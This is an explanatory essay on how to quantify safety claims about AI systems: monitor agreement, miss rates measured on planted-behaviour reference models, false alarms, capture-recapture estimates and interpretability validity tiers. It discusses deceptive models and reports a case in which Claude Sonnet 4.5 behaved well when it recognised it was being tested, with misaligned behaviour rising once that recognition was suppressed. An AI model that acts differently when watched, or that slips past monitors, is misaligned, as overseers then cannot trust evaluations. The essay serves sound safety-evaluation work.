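Suppose two monitors each check 1,000 of a model's answers for deception. Each flags 10, but they never flag the same answer. They agree on 980 of the answers, or 98%. By chance they would have agreed on 98.02%, so kappa is

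(0.98 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) = −0.01

Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) explain in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* that overall agreement is a weighted average of agreement on positive and on negative results, with weights that depend on how common each result is. Here the positives have a weight of only 0.01, so the complete lack of agreement on them barely lowers the overall figure. A developer who reported "98% agreement that the model is honest" would be describing two monitors that never flag the same case.

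A high kappa wouldn't prove the claim either. If both monitors had flagged the same 10 answers, kappa would be 1, but they could both have missed the same 50 deceptive answers. A claim that a behaviour is absent depends on how often the methods miss real cases, and the only direct way to measure that is to run them on known cases, such as reference models with planted behaviours.

If a method misses a share p of real cases, the chance that it misses none of n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

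(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is about 3/n

The table gives the number of cases needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below a given limit.

| Limit on the miss rate | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

Existing reference models fall well short of this. *AuditBench* has 56 models, so even a method that found the planted behaviour in every one would only show a miss rate below about 5%. Those models share 14 behaviours, and a method that finds flattery in one model will probably find it in the next. If the collection amounts to 14 independent cases, the limit rises to 19%. Three hundred paraphrases of one deceptive prompt aren't independent cases either. The best tool in *AuditBench* succeeded 58% of the time, so for now the size of the collection isn't the main obstacle.

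Combining two methods that each miss 10% of cases gives a joint miss rate of 1% if their errors are independent, but a correlation of only 0.1 would raise it to 1.9%. The developer can support the two 10% figures with just 29 clean results per method, but those results can't show that the errors are independent. To be confident that the joint miss rate is below 1%, she needs to run both methods on about 300 cases and find that at least one of them succeeds on each case.

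All these numbers apply only to cases like those tested. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test only for known types of risk with predetermined triggers. A method could catch 3,000 out of 3,000 planted lies about familiar subjects and still miss a kind of deception that nobody thought to plant. One convincing example can be enough to support a claim that a behaviour is present, but a claim that it is absent has to account for every form it could take.

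*the endgame for mechanistic interpretability* argues that claims of impossibility shouldn't rest on samples. One example is the claim that a pathway in a model can't bypass a safeguard unless a specific internal condition holds. Formal methods can prove such a claim for every input within a defined range. The paper says that full verification of today's largest models is unlikely. A proof would also cover only what someone has defined mathematically, which is harder to do for "this model never deceives anyone" than for "this unit stays below 0.5".

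### Tests that a model can recognise

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude's internal activations during a 2025 safety audit as an example of interpretability with a demonstrated practical use.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that year show how measuring a model's internals can affect a claim that a behaviour is absent. In one set of tests, the model showed no misaligned behaviour, but it could often tell it was being tested, which might be why it behaved well. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with recognising a test while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%.

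The original 0% was therefore weak evidence that the model would behave well in real use, however many tests it covered. The 8% isn't necessarily the true rate, though. Subtracting the direction might have stopped the model recognising the test, or it might have made the model behave worse in some other way. Subtracting random directions of the same size would help separate these explanations. So would rewriting the tests until the model no longer recognised them, which doesn't depend on having found the right direction. If steering and rewriting both gave rates near 8%, that would be good evidence that the true rate is close to 8%, because the two methods are unlikely to go wrong in the same way.

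Here the results are in the same units, so a developer could directly set how closely the two methods must agree. If any rate above 1% would block the release, a disagreement between 6% and 10% hardly matters. A disagreement between 0.5% and 3% is smaller but matters more, because only the higher rate would block the release.

### Claims that a monitor will catch a behaviour

A developer may accept that a model sometimes misbehaves and claim instead that a monitor will catch it. This is easier to support than a claim that the model never misbehaves, because the developer can measure the monitor's miss rate. But she also needs to know how often the misbehaviour will occur.

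Suppose people have a million conversations with a model each day and 1 in 100,000 involves the behaviour. That makes 10 real cases a day. A monitor that misses 1% of them will miss one about every ten days. If it also flags 1% of harmless conversations, reviewers will get about 10,000 false alarms a day, and roughly one flag in a thousand will be real.

Yu and colleagues make a similar calculation from benchmark results:

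estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × how common such requests are

Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of the benchmark's requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. These rates differ by only 2.7 percentage points, but hateful or toxic requests were almost three times as common in a collection of real conversations. The estimated frequency of a harmful answer was therefore about 1 in 90,000 for self-harm and 1 in 15,000 for hate and toxicity, a sixfold difference.

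A developer using two monitors has to decide what to do when they disagree. Suppose each catches 90% of real cases and flags 1% of harmless conversations, with independent errors. If a flag from either monitor triggers a review, together they catch 99% of real cases but produce about 19,900 false alarms a day. If both must flag a conversation, false alarms fall to about 100 a day, which makes the system cheaper to run, but the monitors catch only 81% of real cases.

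If either flag is enough, monitors that catch different cases are more useful together than monitors that always agree. But a small overlap is also a warning. Suppose that each monitor flagged 10 conversations, reviewers confirmed that every flag was real, and the two lists had 5 conversations in common. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches with the formula

total = first catch × second catch / number in both

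Here the estimated total is 10 × 10/5, or 20. The monitors found 15 different cases between them, so they probably missed about 5. If they had 9 cases in common, the estimate would be about 11, and they would have found nearly all of them. If they had none in common, the formula would give no finite answer, and there could be any number of undetected cases. The calculation assumes that the monitors' errors are independent. If some cases are hard for both, the monitors will have missed more than the estimate.

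Confirmed overlap has a practical use that overall agreement lacks. A developer can measure it without reference models and keep updating it after release. But it requires reviewers who can tell whether a flag is real, which may be difficult when deception is subtle.

### A rule for how many analyses must agree

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that, among other things, describes the system's general logic and assesses the technical measures that help people interpret its outputs. The Act also gives people a right to a meaningful explanation of certain automated decisions about them. None of these provisions specifies how closely two analyses should agree. *Explanation Multiplicity* quotes them and proposes a rule to fill the gap.

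The provider would list every way of doing the analysis that a competent analyst could defend, run all of them, and convert each result into a plain statement with fixed, published code. The evidence would be good enough to file if

share of analyses giving the most common statement ≥ 1 − α

where α is the tolerance. The paper tests tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, so at least 95%, 90% or 80% of the analyses must produce the same statement. These are the author's own choices. No regulator has to accept them.

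The test case was the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to complete a sentence with the right name. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a statement. The most common statement, at 41% of those, was that the behaviour is mainly in the model's early layers and spread over many components. The next most common, at 28%, was that it is in a few components in the late layers. Two analysts choosing settings at random would have reached different statements 73% of the time.

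Standardising the settings helped only somewhat. The score used to evaluate circuits had the most influence, but fixing it only reduced the rate of conflicting statements to 59%. Fixing the circuit's size and leaving size out of the statement reduced the rate to 27%. At a fixed size, the results were more consistent than for random circuits, so the methods were finding something real, but the results were still not consistent enough to pass.

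The rule helps a regulator, who doesn't have to decide which method is correct. But the share depends on which analyses the provider includes, and a provider could raise it by adding many near-copies of the same method. The paper's figures have a milder version of this problem, because one of the four evaluation scores supplied 52% of the surviving analyses. The loosest tolerance is also not very demanding, since two analysts could still disagree up to 36% of the time when 80% of analyses give the same statement. And if all the analyses share an error, a wrong statement can pass. The results so far come from one small model and one task, though the author has registered a plan to repeat the study on a second model.

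The rule seems reasonable as a minimum for claims that a behaviour is present, since a statement that changes with arbitrary settings can't support a release decision. It is much less suitable for claims that a behaviour is absent. If every analysis has a 60% chance of missing a hidden behaviour, the most common result may well be "nothing found" even when the behaviour exists.

### What the main positions imply

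The Mechanistic Validity framework replaces a single threshold with five tiers, which Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* sets out.

| Tier | What the claim needs in addition to the tier before |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise claim that could prove false, and at least one measurement |
| Causally suggestive | Disrupting the mechanism changes the behaviour more than disrupting random components does |
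| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism reproduces the behaviour, the effect is specific, and the result holds under changed conditions |
| Triangulated | At least two methods with different assumptions find the same mechanism, and researchers report the overlap |
| Validated | A complete account within a stated scope, including a new numerical prediction that came true |

A claim's weakest kind of evidence limits its tier, so an impressive experiment can't make up for an unreliable measurement. Agreement between methods enters only at the fourth tier, after researchers have tested each part of the claim in other ways. That order makes sense because two methods can agree on components that have no specific effect on the behaviour.

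Mechanistic Validity's *measurement theory* treats reliability below 0.5 as too noisy, 0.7 as acceptable, and 0.9 as enough to interpret small differences. It credits these thresholds to Nunnally and warns that they aren't universal laws. But Nunnally accepted 0.7 only for early research, so using it for a safety claim would repeat the misreading that Lance and colleagues found.

A regulator who demanded the fourth tier would currently reject almost every claim about a real language model. *Case Study* describes the name-completion circuit as the most thoroughly analysed in the field, yet rates its causal evidence only as suggestive and its evidence of generalising as weak. The framework also isn't settled. Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* puts "triangulated" below "mechanistically supported" and says that no published paper has reached the top tier, whereas *Verdicts* gives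 work on a small model trained on modular addition as an example that has. The tiers also grade claims that a mechanism exists, so they offer little help with a claim that a model has no hidden behaviour.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* argues that claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Its main example is a neuron in a translation model that activates for sentences about doctors, which the model translates using masculine words. In a dataset where every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, "this neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" fit equally well. Only the first reading would mean that the model infers gender from profession. Any number of methods could agree on either reading, because the data can't distinguish the two. Deciding between them requires sentences for which they make different predictions, such as one about a female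 doctor.

This implies that a safety claim should specify in advance which results would count against it, and that agreement should count only on cases where a wrong explanation would probably fail. Ninety per cent agreement on a few dozen such cases could be more persuasive than 99% on thousands of ordinary ones. In the paper, action requires successful predictions as well as falsifiability and reproducibility. The paper rates probes as reproducible but only "maybe" falsifiable and predictive, which suggests that even a very repeatable probe shouldn't support a safety claim on its own.

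Orgad and colleagues would judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible outside the field. They want researchers to name who will act on a finding, specify the action, and show that it works better than simpler alternatives such as prompting or further training. By this standard, two methods agree well enough when they lead to the same successful action. The different scores from SHAP and LIME for Patient 22 wouldn't have mattered if both had led the cardiologist to recheck the same entry.

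Judging by actions works well when people can soon tell whether the action succeeded. An engineer who removes a component to stop a model inserting commas can check the output the same day. A decision to release a model because two methods found no deception may look successful for months even if the methods were wrong. Orgad and colleagues' standard therefore needs reference cases most when the stakes are highest.

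Some researchers also argue that alignment can't be fully established without interpretability, because alignment concerns what a model is trying to achieve as well as what it does. The usual reasoning is that a deceptive model could easily give reassuring answers, but disguising its internal processing would be much harder. Some interpretability researchers who once accepted this argument now think it applies a stricter standard to behavioural tests than to interpretability. Behavioural tests can be fooled, but interpretability methods miss things too, and nobody knows how to show that a search of a model's internals was complete. Without a major breakthrough, these researchers expect neither approach to be highly reliable for systems much more intelligent than people. They still want to use internal readings, because these can catch some cases that behavioural tests miss.

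On this view, a developer should set a threshold for the share of deceptive models that all her safeguards miss, rather than set a high threshold for interpretability alone and discard it when it fails. Suppose a behavioural test misses 20% of deceptive models and a probe misses 40%. The probe alone is far too weak to support an absence claim, but if the errors are independent, only 8% of deceptive models will get past both. With an error correlation of 0.3, 14% will, which is still fewer than get past the behavioural test alone. To claim that her combined safeguards catch 99.9% of deceptive models, the developer would need about 3,000 independent and realistic reference cases without a single joint miss.
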